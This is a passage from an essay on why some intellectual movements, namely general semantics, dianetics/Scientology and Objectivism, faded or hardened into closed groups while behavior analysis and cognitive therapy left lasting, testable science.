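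Membership peaked almost twenty years after Korzybski's death, so the loss of the leader explains less of the decline than it might seem to. His absence may still have hurt the doctrine. He had said that others would soon supersede his work, and Lee described its premises as based on the data of 1933 and open to change. But in 1972 Kendig wrote that the less training people had, the more they called Korzybski outdated, and that he had been too modest. This answers critics by faulting their training. A defender on LessWrong replied similarly that somebody well trained in general semantics wouldn't even ask whether a criticism "is" all wrong, because the question assumes that things must be either right or wrong.

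Kendig (1968), in *Reflections on the State of the Discipline, 1968*, blamed the shortage of trained people. She guessed that in 34 years she had known about 30 people who had adequately mastered the system. She thought it had been a "great error" to encourage popular books and societies before training a few people thoroughly, and said that she and Korzybski had needed the money. Her estimate is hard to use as evidence because she judged mastery herself, without a test that others could apply. General semantics did have people willing to teach it. In 1952 Lee counted courses at about 25 colleges and about 100 teachers who used the material in other courses. If Kendig's figure is right, it also points to a problem with the method, since a technique that so few people can learn in 34 years cannot do much for public sanity.

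Sempere has a "nagging doubt" about whether the courses worked. The evidence is too thin to settle this, but Hayakawa, the movement's most successful teacher, apparently didn't use the method much. He told an interviewer in 1990 that to carry general semantics around all the time he would have to be "more obsessed than I have ever been." Sempere adds that mastering the method may not have been worth the time even for people who could do it. Lee partly conceded this in 1952, when he asked his fellow speech teachers why anyone with established research should interrupt it to take on something else.

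Lack of money hurt the movement early on. Kendig says it pushed the Institute into popularizing, and it may have prevented the testing program Lee wanted. But bequests the Institute received around 2000 paid for a building in Fort Worth and did not bring back the members, so money alone would not have saved the movement by then.

The best-supported explanation is that general semantics had few good ideas of its own. In *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, the science writer Martin Gardner called *Science and Sanity* a "repetitious mish-mash of sound ideas" borrowed from abler thinkers and mixed with confused ideas. He considered general semantics a borderline case, much less absurd than dianetics. gjm, a LessWrong commenter who quoted these passages, took them to mean that the good parts were not original. The theory of the cortex and thalamus, which was supposed to explain the training's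 effects on health, was original, but Korzybski's followers later dropped it as neurologically unsound.

Korzybski wrote in the 1920s that much of what he had to say "has been said before by many others." Bringing scattered ideas together can be useful, but it is a weak basis for a movement, because anyone can learn without a three-week seminar, from a paperback, that a map is not the territory.

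Sempere does not discuss universities, which seem at least as important as most of the causes he gives. Cole and Pelaprat (2017) argue that the way communication studies became institutionalized pushed some of its early ideas, including those of general semantics, to the margins. Lee had noted in 1952 that no college had a department or a professorship in general semantics. Its teachers held posts in English, speech or psychology, so their careers depended on colleagues with other interests. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the movement could recruit students but had no jobs to give them. Lee also wrote that objections from philosophers and other scholars deserved a serious, point-by-point reply, but he did not give one because, he said, they dealt with only a small part of the discipline.

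### What outlived the movement

Hayakawa's textbook, later retitled *Language in Thought and Action*, brought general semantics to far more readers than *Science and Sanity* did. It influenced Neil Postman, a critic of television and other media, who took over *ETC.* in 1976. He had helped found a graduate program at New York University in media ecology, the study of how media shape thought. He liked to call it "general semantics writ large," a phrase quoted in the Institute of General Semantics' *General Semantics Other Fields*.

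The psychotherapist Albert Ellis, who acknowledged a debt to Korzybski, developed rational emotive behavior therapy, an early form of cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients learn to challenge the beliefs that upset them. A man who fails an exam and concludes "I am a failure" has made much the same mistake as the teacher with the missing essays. Unlike Korzybski, therapists in this tradition can measure whether patients recover.

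Science fiction portrayed general semantics favorably. A. E. van Vogt's novel *The World of Null-A*, first serialized in a magazine in 1945, has a superhuman hero trained in non-Aristotelian thinking. His name, Gilbert Gosseyn, is a pun on "go sane." According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *General Semantics*, the magazine editor John W. Campbell also spread the interest to other writers, and the movement probably had some influence on Hubbard's dianetics.

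Yudkowsky has named van Vogt's novel as an influence. In the LessWrong discussion of Gardner, one reader of *Science and Sanity* recognized much of it in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. Both works bring together other people's ideas on language, science and error, and aim to change readers' mental habits. Another commenter, gjm, who admitted having read little Korzybski, thought the Sequences were clearer and their original parts were right more often.

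The closest institutional parallel is the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops much as the Institute did. When a member of the public asked whether the failure of general semantics had shaped the center's strategy, a staff member agreed that the movement was in some sense a forerunner but said its influence was mostly indirect. One former employee had read a good deal about it and often brought it up. Another reply recommended Sempere's analysis. Neither reply mentioned anything the center had done differently because of general semantics.

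## How did dianetics and Objectivism outlast failed tests and internal splits?

General semantics shrank without facing a rigorous test by outsiders. Dianetics failed two such tests in its first few years, yet its successor, the Church of Scientology, is still active. L. Ron Hubbard announced dianetics in May 1950, in Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* and in a book, *Dianetics: The Modern Science of Mental Health*. In *An Experimental Investigation of Hubbard's Engram Hypothesis (Dianetics)* (1959), Fox, Davis and Lebovit thought that most of the theory came, in oversimplified form, from general semantics, cybernetics and existing schools of psychology, and that its one new idea was the engram.

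### Testing the engram

Hubbard used "engram" to mean a recording that the mind makes while a person is unconscious or in pain. He held that when awareness fails, a second system, the reactive mind, takes over and records everything, whereas psychologists generally held that people retain less as they become less aware. In Hubbard's theory, a patient who was under anesthesia when a surgeon said "this one will never be strong" might feel weak for years without knowing why. In dianetic therapy, or auditing, a practitioner takes the patient back through the episode until the recording loses its power. Hubbard called a person with no engrams left a "clear," and credited clears with perfect recall, freedom from many illnesses, and greater intelligence.

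Dianetics made claims that were unusually easy to check. If the mind records everything, an auditor should be able to recover words read aloud to someone who was unconscious. If auditing makes people more intelligent, their test scores should rise more than those of people who were not audited.

In 1951, Hubbard's foundation published test scores for 88 people from before and after auditing. Their average IQ scores had risen, and the foundation credited the therapy. But the study had no control group, so the gain could have come from practice with the tests. The same problem undermined Trainor's early experiment on general semantics.

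Harvey Fischer, a doctoral student at New York University, added the missing comparison in 1953. He studied 36 people in three groups, balanced by age and education, which received no therapy, 1 to 15 hours, or 16 to 36 hours. A dianetic center recruited people for the therapy and its own experienced auditors gave it, so nobody could blame a failure on unskilled outsiders. Everyone took intelligence and arithmetic tests before and after, with different questions the second time, and a sentence-completion test scored for personality conflicts. Fischer kept the results from the center until the study was over.

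The amount of therapy made no systematic difference to intelligence, mathematics or personality conflicts. If anything, scores tended to fall. Fischer limited his conclusion to similar people and similar tests, and he expected supporters to reply that patients needed more hours. With only twelve people in each group, he could have missed a small benefit, though Hubbard had promised more than that. He balanced the groups instead of assigning people at random, so they may have differed in ways he did not measure.

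Fox and colleagues tested the engram itself. The Dianetic Research Foundation in Los Angeles cooperated and supplied both the auditors and the subject, a male employee of about 30. The foundation's representatives said that he could already hear past conversations from his engrams in his mind, word for word. The experiment began in 1950 and went as follows:

1. A physician injected the man with sodium pentothal, tested him, and declared him unconscious.
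2. Everyone left the room except one experimenter, who read him 35 words from a physics textbook. At the foundation's suggestion, the experimenter pinched the man's hand during the last 18 words, because pain was supposed to fix the engram.
3. Both sides recorded the reading, and a colleague of the experimenters held the recordings.
4. Two days later the auditors began trying to recover the passage. After two hours without success, they proposed to continue at the foundation.

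About six weeks later the foundation reported on 31 hours of auditing. The man had produced phrases such as "three additional factors must be considered" and several remarks about an equation, none of them related to the passage. Fox and colleagues noted that he and the auditors had ample opportunity to see the experimenter carrying a physics book, which may explain the remarks about an equation. They repeatedly asked for further reports but never got one.

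A single success would have been strong evidence for Hubbard, because nobody recites 35 words in order by luck. One person's failure is weaker evidence against him, and Fox and colleagues acknowledged that someone might succeed another time, but they considered the result "fairly conclusive" because the conditions were well controlled. The foundation had also chosen the man itself, its own auditors had worked with him for more than thirty hours, and Hubbard said he had already done the same thing with surgical patients.

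### From therapy to church

Neither experiment seems to have made much difference to the movement's supporters. *Hubbard Bubble, Dianetics Trouble* (Menadue, 2018) reports 389 references to dianetics or Scientology in 4,431 issues of science fiction magazines from 1949 to 1999. Critics made logical and scientific objections from the start, and supporters answered with obfuscation or attacks on the critics. Campbell was promoting dianetics himself, and his magazine carried 48 of the 57 references in 1950. But of the sixteen stories Menadue found that used dianetics, fourteen were satirical or derogatory, and Hubbard wrote one of the other two.

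Dianetics nearly ended because it ran out of money. Its foundations expanded quickly and spent more than they earned, and in 1952 the one in Wichita, Kansas, where Hubbard was based, went bankrupt. A businessman who had financed that foundation bought its assets, including the rights to dianetics, so Hubbard lost control of it for about two years. He started a new doctrine, Scientology, and its first church was incorporated in December 1953.

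Scientology teaches that a person is an immortal spirit who has lived many lives, and that auditing can reach memories of those lives. This made the central claims much harder to test. An experimenter can compare a patient's account of an operation with a recording of it, but has nothing to compare with a memory of dying on another planet. The church has also reinterpreted dianetics to fit this doctrine. On its website, which Menadue quotes, it says that dianetics dealt with the human spirit all along, "though it might not have guessed it in its early publication."

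Religious status also gave the church some protection from regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration had seized Scientology's E-meters, which auditors use to measure changes in the skin's electrical resistance, because it said their labels made false medical claims. In 1971 a federal judge agreed about the claims but let the church keep using the devices in religious counseling, with a warning that they have no medical use. The government could require that warning because medical claims can be tested, but it had no way to test what the counseling did for the spirit. The church outlived Hubbard, who died in 1986.

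### Rand's circle and the break of 1968

Ayn Rand's Objectivism holds that reality is independent of anyone's wishes, that reason is the only way to know it, and that people should pursue their own happiness under laissez-faire capitalism. Most of this is philosophy, which experiments cannot refute. The movement's troubles came from disputes over who could speak for it.

*In the Ayn Rand Archive*, by the historian Jennifer Burns, describes how Rand's circle formed. Nathaniel Branden, a 19-year-old student, wrote fan letters to Rand, already a bestselling novelist, and she invited him to her house. He brought his girlfriend Barbara, whom he married in 1953. In 1955 he and Rand began an affair. Both spouses consented, but Rand insisted on keeping it secret. A group that included the economist Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, met at her home for weekly discussions. After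 reviewers harshly criticized her novel *Atlas Shrugged* in 1957, Nathaniel started what became the Nathaniel Branden Institute, which played taped lectures in hundreds of cities. He also offered Objectivist psychotherapy, which taught patients to judge themselves and others morally and to control their emotions through reason.

In 1968 Rand learned that Nathaniel Branden had been hiding another affair for years. She denounced both Brandens in her magazine, *The Objectivist*, accusing Nathaniel of failing to practice what he preached, but did not tell readers about her own relationship with him.

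*In Answer to Ayn Rand* gave Barbara Branden's account of the institute's end a few weeks later. Rand had refused to support any lecture organization that involved Nathaniel, so Barbara and her colleagues planned a smaller one without him and gave Rand a ten-page report with 47 pages of financial projections. At a meeting that lasted from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., Rand spent less than an hour on the plan and rejected it, objecting to an arrangement about the lease. Barbara then agreed to close the institute, although she thought she had the legal right to continue. According to Rand, the plan contained no relevant facts and the money depended on her name. Both accounts come from parties to the quarrel, but they agree that neither woman was willing to have the institute run without Rand's approval.

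Unusually for a founder, Rand then announced that Objectivism was not an organized movement and that she would endorse no school or organization as its representative. Followers could form local study groups if they did not act as her spokesmen or work with Objectivism's "avowed enemies." She also listed the only authentic sources on her philosophy. According to Rand scholar Chris Sciabarra's 2025 Notablog essay *The Ayn Rand Institute & Ayn Rand Archives*, the list included the Brandens' past articles in her magazines but not their future work.

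Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, wrote the harshest account of these years, *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972), which compares the movement with Communist parties and religious cults. He had briefly belonged to the circle in 1958 and left after a bitter quarrel, so he had a grudge. Other accounts support some of his charges better than others.

| Rothbard's charge | Other evidence |
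|---|---|
| Followers had to sign a loyalty oath to Rand in 1968 | Burns also reports loyalty oaths, along with threatened lawsuits |
| Followers had to take her side without learning the facts | Burns says that Rand's charges were unspecified. Barbara Branden wrote that the students were confused |
| Relatives had to break with the Brandens | Leonard Peikoff, Rand's later heir, was Barbara's first cousin and stopped speaking to her |
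| Signers promised never to read Nathaniel's later work | Rand disowned that work, which is milder than forbidding it |
| Leaders used psychotherapy to control members | Burns reports that patients came out badly scarred, and that Nathaniel later admitted doing harm |
| Members informed on one another and feared to joke | Rothbard's own anecdotes |

He seems to have been right about the main events of 1968 and about the therapy. His account of daily life is harder to trust. He writes, for example, that followers could not enjoy food for its own sake, and that one leading member secretly doubted his own existence but was afraid to ask Rand about it.

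### Peikoff, Kelley and the closed system

Rand died in 1982 and left her estate to Peikoff, a philosopher who had studied with her since the 1950s. The Ayn Rand Institute opened in 1985 to spread her ideas. David Kelley, a philosophy professor, worked with the institute. In 1989 a writer in an Objectivist newsletter demanded that the movement shun people who, like Kelley, had spoken to libertarian groups. Rand had despised libertarians for pursuing freedom without a philosophy to justify it. Kelley replied that being wrong is different from being evil, that Objectivists might learn something from people they disagreed with, and that Objectivism "is not a closed system."

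Peikoff (1989), in *Fact and Value*, argued that Objectivism is a closed system, meaning a doctrine whose followers regard its basic content as fixed by the founder and count any revision as something else. He thought that philosophy deals only with questions that people in any era can consider, and that its principles come before the growth of knowledge and so do not change with it. He also thought that changing any element of an integrated philosophy destroys the whole. Finally, he argued that anyone may develop or reject Rand's ideas, but that honesty requires them not to call the result "Objectivism", because that is the name of what she achieved. He applied this to his own books, which he described as only interpretations.

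The argument about the name is the strongest of these. A reader who picks up a book on Objectivism wants to know whether the ideas are Rand's. Using the name only for her philosophy makes that clear, credits later thinkers for what they add, and keeps Rand from being blamed for their mistakes. Rand had made the same argument in 1980, when she wrote that anyone using the name for a philosophy of his own was trying "to put thoughts into my brain." Freud had asked for similar control over the word "psychoanalysis."

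Kelley, who founded the Atlas Society, replied in 1990 with *Truth and Toleration in Objectivism*. He pointed out that no major philosophy had worked the way Peikoff described. Platonists argued with Plato and with one another, and St. Augustine turned Plato's realm of ideal Forms into a heaven with a personal God. Rand's philosophical essays would fit in one volume, and she had said almost nothing about propositions, proof or induction (reasoning from particular observations to general laws). Others would have to fill these gaps, and doing so might show that some of her principles needed changing.

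Kelley made an exception for axioms, such as the law that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, since any evidence against them would have to assume them. He argued that Rand's other principles rest on evidence, so new evidence can change them. Just as physicists kept most of what Newton discovered when they adopted Einstein's theory, a philosopher could correct Rand without destroying her system. Kelley concluded that Peikoff's rule left Objectivists with a bad choice between bending their thinking to fit her texts and being ready to stop calling themselves Objectivists over the smallest disagreement with her philosophy.

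Peikoff has a good answer to this last point. If "Objectivist" only means "someone who agrees with Rand," a thinker loses nothing by giving up the label, and nobody has to bend their beliefs to keep it. Kelley's rule also needs a boundary. He said that the essential principles set it, but people may disagree about which principles are essential. Two years after Kelley published his book, his review *Peikoff's Summa* (1992) called Peikoff's exposition of Rand the first comprehensive and "generally accurate map" of Objectivism. The two men evidently agreed about most of what she had taught.

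Peikoff's other arguments are weaker. He compared Rand's works to the US Constitution, whose meaning he said nobody can alter, but Americans have amended the Constitution 27 times. Sciabarra asks which of Rand's opinions the closed system includes. Rand thought homosexuality immoral and rejected the idea of a woman president. If these opinions are part of Objectivism, many of its defenders are not Objectivists. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of her opinions belong to it.

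The naming question would have mattered less if people could have given up the label without being excluded. Peikoff asked anyone who agreed with Kelley to "drop out of our movement." In the preface to the second edition of his book *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand* (2000), Kelley wrote that the movement had "set in motion the machinery of excommunication." The Institute ended its association with him and warned campus clubs not to invite him, and agreement with Peikoff's article became a test for taking part in conferences. Someone could accept Peikoff's rule about the name and still think the Institute should keep inviting people who broke it.

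Peikoff's article also gave followers a way to dismiss critics. He argued that any truth has consequences for human life, so judging an idea false also means judging the mental process behind it. He held that a large enough error in philosophy implies evasion, a deliberate refusal to think. He allowed for honest mistakes, but thought that among followers of the movements he called inherently dishonest, nearly all such mistakes were made by the very young. By this reasoning, an adult who rejects a central part of Objectivism has already shown a flaw in his character. Peikoff said he had previously attributed attacks on Rand's moral judgments only to the attackers' "cowardice or psychopathology," but now understood their philosophical cause.

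He did answer Kelley's arguments in detail, and he reasonably asked what could show that a person is irrational if the content of their ideas never can. Kelley's answer was to look at how people argue, and to be tolerant until there is evidence of irrationality. This rule is better for research because it lets critics be heard before anyone has decided whether their criticism is true. Kelley wrote in 2000 that, as far as he knew, no leading figure on the other side had answered his book in print.

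### A defense of schisms

The Institute later defended its record in *Of Schisms, Public and Private*, a 2022 article by Ghate and Binswanger that its board approved. They argue that serious people often split, as when Newton and Leibniz feuded over the calculus and Thomas Jefferson and John Adams did not speak for a decade. They say a movement whose members never disagreed would be "cultish." In their view, people should cooperate while they agree on the work and separate when they do not, and separation penalizes nobody.

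The two sides of an Objectivist split could not separate on equal terms. An Objectivist who fell out of favor with the Ayn Rand Institute lost access to its conferences and student clubs, and sometimes to Rand's papers. Mathematicians, by contrast, could use Newton's methods or Leibniz's notation without belonging to either camp, and they eventually kept the better notation.

A split could weaken the movement intellectually, as John McCaskey's case shows. McCaskey sat on the Institute's board and questioned the account of induction and the history of science in work by Peikoff and David Harriman. Induction was one of the gaps Kelley had listed in 1990. When McCaskey resigned from the board in 2010 under pressure from Peikoff, the movement lost someone able to check its attempt to fill that gap. Ghate and Binswanger regret that the Institute let part of the dispute become public, and say that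 outsiders could not judge it from that part alone. They also quote Peikoff's statement that he had vetoed only two people before McCaskey in 25 years, but even one veto can discourage other critics.

The Institute has also lost donors. Its board removed Carl Barney, a wealthy supporter, by a vote of 11 to 0 in 2019. Ayn Rand Contra Human Nature (2022), a critic's blog, repeats a report that the loss of his money led the Institute to lay off almost a third of its staff. The Institute evidently recovered, since Grantable, a database of charities, lists it with $32.1 million in revenue and $54.0 million in assets for 2024.

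### Scholars and the archive

Academics largely ignored Rand for decades. In *The Russian Radical Eludes Ayn Rand's Critics*, Sciabarra (2026) names only one exception before the field grew in the mid-to-late 1990s, an anthology from 1984. In 1999 he helped found *The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies*, which published more than 400 articles by nearly 200 authors in over two decades. Contributors ranged from Kelley to the Marxist philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Only one was affiliated with the Institute at the time, and he later apologized publicly for his article and called for a boycott of the journal. Other scholars connected with the Institute have published through the Ayn Rand Society, a group within the American Philosophical Association, and in *A Companion to Ayn Rand* (2016), which Sciabarra calls superb.

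Much of this scholarship depends on Rand's papers, which the Institute controls. Sciabarra asked for her college transcript in the 1990s. He says the archive offered to let him study it if he gave the archive his findings and never published them. In 2016 the archive refused Robert Campbell, another contributor to the journal, because he had been "disrespectful" of the Institute and some of its scholars. Burns gained access as a doctoral student, when the Institute was seeking academic respectability, and used the papers for about eight years. Fearing she would lose access, she avoided people the Institute disliked until her book was in press. The estate required her to submit the whole manuscript before it let her quote unpublished material, and it gave permission although the book was critical of Rand.

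Her work showed why outside access to the archive mattered. Sciabarra had noticed in 1998 that one three-sentence paragraph of Rand's journals differed in six places between two published versions. Burns compared the published journals with the originals and found changes on nearly every page, some of which altered Rand's meaning. A closed system depends on an exact record of what its founder wrote, and Rand's estate had approved an inexact one. Readers could spot some of the changes by comparing published versions, but only people with access to the originals could see the full extent of the editing. Burns recalls that the heavy editing was an open secret by the time she arrived, and that a visiting scholar loyal to the Institute complained loudly about it in the archive.

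Access has since improved. Notablog reports that the archive has admitted more scholars with no tie to the Institute, has transcribed more than 3,250 handwritten pages, and plans to transcribe the rest within five years. Many documents are already online and open to anyone. Sciabarra still worries that staff could require a loyalty test for access to the others.

### What supporters pay for

The Institute now mainly distributes books and teaches. It has given teachers more than 5 million copies of Rand's books and runs essay contests for students. In 2025 it announced plans for live courses, an "intellectual incubator" for young writers and speakers, and a master's degree in Objectivist studies. Its chief executive, Tal Tsfany, told that year's conference that people were welcome to add to Rand's ideas but asked them not to call the result "open Objectivism."

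Scientific work survives differently. A biologist who buys an enzyme to cut DNA finds out the same day whether it works and buys another brand if it doesn't, so the manufacturer cannot rely on loyalty to keep customers whose experiments fail. A donor to the Institute pays to spread Rand's ideas and can check how many books it has given away, but that number would be the same whether the ideas were right or wrong. Someone who buys *Atlas Shrugged* pays for a novel and can enjoy it without agreeing with its philosophy.

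Scientology gets most of its money from its members, who buy auditing and courses. They can tell whether they feel better, but not whether the auditing helped. Suppose 1,000 people try a therapy that does nothing, and 100 of them happen to feel much better over the next few months. The other 900 leave. The 100 who stay pay for more courses, train as auditors and sincerely tell newcomers how much the therapy helped them. A newcomer who asks every member will hear 100 success stories and no failures. An experiment like Fischer's has little effect on such a group, because the people it might have persuaded have already left.

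The same difference explains why splits did so little damage. A research group that expels its best critic produces worse results, and outsiders who rely on those results notice. But when Objectivists split in 1989, the Institute kept its donors, Kelley attracted supporters who had drifted away from the movement, and Rand's novels continued to sell to readers who had heard of neither man.

Philosophy rarely produces anything as easy to check as an enzyme, so it would be unfair to judge Objectivism by that standard alone. A fairer test is whether philosophers with no particular interest in Rand use her arguments in their own work, for example whether her theory of concepts comes up regularly in their writing on concepts. The growth of Rand studies is weaker evidence, because much of that work is about what she meant, how her ideas developed or how she influenced others. Scholars can study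 these subjects well without believing her, and their work doesn't by itself show that Objectivism has made a lasting contribution to philosophy.

The master's degree may bring another kind of outside judgment. *Tal Tsfany Unveils ARI's Ambitions for Mainstreaming Objectivism*, in the Institute's own journal, New Ideal, says that the Institute aims to become an accredited university by 2028. Accreditors are independent of the Institute and can turn it down. But they look at things such as teaching, staff and finances, so an accredited program could still teach that Objectivism was complete when Rand died.

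## Why did behavior analysis and cognitive therapy leave lasting science?

B. F. Skinner had much in common with Hubbard and Rand. He thought most of his profession had taken a wrong turn, his followers set up their own journals and meetings, and he wrote a novel about a community run on his principles. Yet teachers, clinicians and drug researchers with no interest in his philosophy still use his methods.

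### Pigeons, pens and schedules

Skinner trained at Harvard around 1930. In *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, the text of a 1979 symposium, he recalled that Watson, the founder of behaviorism, wanted a science of behavior but had "very few results to offer." Skinner learned more from Harvard's physiologists, who studied reflexes, in which a stimulus sets off a response, as food sets off salivation. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Skinner distinguished such responses from behavior that an animal emits without an observable trigger. He called this behavior "operant" and studied how its consequences make it more or less frequent.

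In a typical experiment, a hungry pigeon stands alone in a chamber and pecks at a disk, and some of the pecks release grain. A pen draws a line on a moving roll of paper and steps upward with each peck, so a steep line means fast pecking. A consequence that makes a response more frequent is a reinforcer, and the rule for which responses earn it is a schedule of reinforcement. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster found that each schedule produces a characteristic pattern:

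| Schedule | When food comes | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every 50th peck | A pause after food, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | After 50 pecks on average, unpredictably | Fast pecking with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | After the first peck once 5 minutes have passed | A long pause, then faster and faster pecking |
| Variable interval | After the first peck once an unpredictable time has passed | Slower, steady pecking |

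Skinner distrusted group averages, because an average may describe no animal in the group. If one pigeon learns suddenly on Monday and another on Thursday, their average shows gradual learning, though neither bird learned gradually. His experimenters waited until one animal responded at a steady rate, changed one condition, watched the rate, and then restored the old condition. If the rate returned to its earlier level, the changed condition had probably caused the difference. Another laboratory could repeat this with its own pigeon, and because a machine recorded the responses, the record did not depend on whether the researchers admired Skinner.

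Skinner's plans for society had no such check. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of about a thousand people who work about four hours a day and leave government to a small board of planners. Children learn self-control through graded exercises. In one, a small child gets a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, which shows any lick, and may eat it later only if the sugar is intact. The community's founder treats every custom as an experiment, but Skinner made up the results. Twin Oaks, a commune founded in Virginia in 1967 on the book's model, still exists, but its members gave up behaviorism long ago.

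### A separate literature

In 1971 the psychologist David Krantz concluded from citation patterns that operant researchers and other psychologists worked in separate worlds. Skinner's followers had founded the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (JEAB) in 1958, and its papers cited the journal unusually often. *An Empirical Update (1969–1989) of D. L. Krantz's Thesis* tracked these citations for two more decades. JEAB still had a higher self-citation rate than related journals, but its rate had fallen more than theirs. Over the same years, some of those journals cited JEAB less and less. Behavior analysts were apparently reading more of other people's work while others read less of theirs, so the group's own insularity cannot fully explain the divide.

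More recent numbers come from *Modest Proposal*, a satirical essay from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI) that recommends abolishing every journal and society in the field. JEAB ranked 117th among the most-cited science journals in 1972 and 4,101st in 2023, though the later list includes far more journals. The most-cited psychology papers have at least 22 times as many citations as the most-cited papers in behavior analysis journals. The *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* (JABA), founded in 1968, has averaged about 2,700 citations a year this century, against more than 10,000 for *Behaviour Research and Therapy*. ABAI's *Is Applied Behavior Analysis Stuck* (2024) adds that many behavioral journals get more citations from their own articles than from any other journal, and that people who cite JABA tend to cite its older articles.

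Skinner blamed the separation on editors. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he wrote that the standard journals would not publish experiments on single animals, so his followers had to start their own, which few outsiders read. The satirical essay answers that mainstream journals published some of the most creative operant researchers before 1958. Some had learned to persuade skeptical reviewers, which the new journals made unnecessary. Editors probably turned down a lot of good work, but a movement that reviews its own papers loses regular outside scrutiny. Skinner himself wrote that the insularity "has been costly."

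Skinner's account of superstition shows one drawback of a founder-centered school. In 1948 he gave hungry pigeons food every few seconds regardless of what they did, and most of them developed odd routines, such as turning in circles. He concluded that the food had accidentally reinforced whatever each bird was doing when the food arrived. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and found that most birds ended up pecking as feeding time approached, which accidental reinforcement would not predict. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a 2022 review, found little support for Skinner's explanation in basic or applied research and suggested that behavior analysts had kept using it more because of their training than because of evidence. The reviewers were behavior analysts themselves, so the school could correct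 its founder, but doing so took decades.

*Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* argues that the isolation of behavior analysts also hurt mainstream psychology by helping to keep many findings about how consequences affect behavior out of its theories.

### What outsiders took up

Pharmacologists were among the first outsiders to use operant methods. In 1955 Peter Dews, a Harvard pharmacologist who later helped found JEAB, reported that the same dose of a sedative could slow a pigeon's pecking on a fixed-interval schedule and speed it up on a fixed-ratio one. A drug's effect therefore depended on what the animal was doing. A steady rate of pecking gave researchers a sensitive measure of that effect, which they could use whatever they thought of Skinner's philosophy.

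Clinicians apply the same logic to one person at a time. Suppose a child with a severe disability hits his own head. In a functional analysis, a therapist runs several kinds of short sessions. In some, hitting gets the child attention, in others it gets him out of a task, and in others he is alone and nothing follows. If he hits himself often only when it ends a task, the therapist can teach him to ask for a break instead. A 2003 review of this method has more than a thousand citations and ranks second on ABAI's list of the century's most cited articles in behavior analysis journals. Five of the eleven articles on the list concern classroom management or positive behavior support, which schools use to prevent disruption by teaching and rewarding good conduct. Some of those citations must come from insiders, but thousands of teachers have used positive behavior support without joining a school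 of psychology.

Practitioners of applied behavior analysis, the practical branch, now work largely with autistic children. Fedorov (2019) found that 597 of the 7,211 articles published in the two main journals from 1958 to 2017 were about autism, and 98 percent of those appeared in the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis. The treatment became famous in 1987, when the psychologist Ole Ivar Lovaas reported on 19 young children who had received about 40 hours of it a week. Nine of them reached normal IQ scores and passed first grade in ordinary classes, compared with one of 40 children in the comparison groups. Lovaas had not assigned the children to groups at random, and his therapists sometimes slapped a child on the thigh.

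Many autistic adults object to the aims of the treatment as well as its methods. They say therapists drilled them to make eye contact and to stop harmless movements, such as hand-flapping, so that they would look normal, and that this was exhausting or traumatic. In an online survey that Henny Kupferstein published in 2018, nearly half of the autistic people who had received the treatment met her threshold for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Behavior analysts replied that her sample and questions were biased, that punishment is now rare, and that good practitioners choose goals that matter to the child. The criticism of her sample is fair, since volunteers for an online survey are seldom typical, but it does not show that the treatment is harmless, and trials in this field have rarely recorded harms.

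Evidence from outside the school is also weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2020 Micheal Sandbank and colleagues pooled studies of treatments for young autistic children. When they counted only randomized trials, newer, more play-based programs still showed positive effects, but traditional behavioral programs did not. Some of the newer programs use behavior analysts' techniques. *Umbrella Review*, a 2026 overview of mental health treatments for autistic young people, found a small benefit from behavioral therapies, with very low certainty. It found better evidence that cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) reduces autistic children's anxiety. CBT comes partly from behavior therapy and partly from the work of a psychoanalyst who became disappointed with psychoanalysis.

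### Beck tests his teachers' theory

Aaron Beck began as a neurologist and came to psychiatry through a compulsory six-month rotation. He trained at the Philadelphia Psychoanalytic Institute and wanted to make psychoanalysis respectable to scientists. *How an anomalous finding led to a new system of psychotherapy* (Beck, 2006) describes how he tested his teachers' theory that depressed people feel rage at others, repress it, and turn it against themselves. If dreams reveal what people repress, depressed patients should have unusually hostile dreams. Beck scored patients' dreams on a hostility scale and found that depressed patients' dreams were less hostile than those of patients who were not depressed. In the depressed patients' dreams, other people rejected, deserted or thwarted the dreamer.

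Such dreams could still fit the theory if they expressed a need to suffer that came from guilt over hidden rage. Beck tested this in experiments and did not find the need to suffer either. He also noticed that patients described their waking lives in the same terms as their dreams, and concluded that their bleak view of themselves was the basic problem, not a disguise for something deeper.

*Does the cognitive therapy of depression rest on a mistake?* (2017) questions whether the dream study tested psychoanalysis at all, arguing that Beck misread Freud, who did not hold that forbidden feelings appear openly in dreams. A reply, *The cognitive therapy of depression rests on substantial theoretical, empirical and clinical foundations*, says that this criticism judges Beck by British psychoanalytic ideas that Beck is unlikely to have encountered in his American training. The dispute matters for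 the history of psychoanalysis, but it cannot show whether cognitive therapy relieves depression.

Beck's own account also leaves out how much he owed to psychoanalysts. Rosner's *Three Myths and Truths about Beck's Early Years* (2018) draws on Beck's private papers to describe this influence. From 1950 to 1952, Beck studied under David Rapaport, who was building a psychoanalytic theory of thinking, and his training analyst, Leon Saul, introduced him to research with a seminar on measuring hostility in dreams. Others around Saul who faced similar results protected the theory, and one colleague, Edith Sheppard, threw away data that did not support her hypotheses. Beck instead changed the theory, and he wrote in 1968 that he had begun to "quaver" in his belief that "20,000 analysts can't be wrong."

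Beck's break with psychoanalysis was mostly the psychoanalysts' doing. In 1960 the American Psychoanalytic Association deferred his application for membership because his patients had needed only two years of analysis, and the committee doubted that anyone could be free of symptoms so soon. It deferred his second application in 1961. Rosner thinks the association was really punishing Saul for taking liberties with orthodox technique. After Beck presented his new therapy to the Philadelphia society in the late 1960s, the members told him to stop calling himself an analyst. When he tried calling himself a behavior therapist, Joseph Wolpe, a leader of that school, told him he wasn't a behavior therapist either.

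### A therapy anyone could copy

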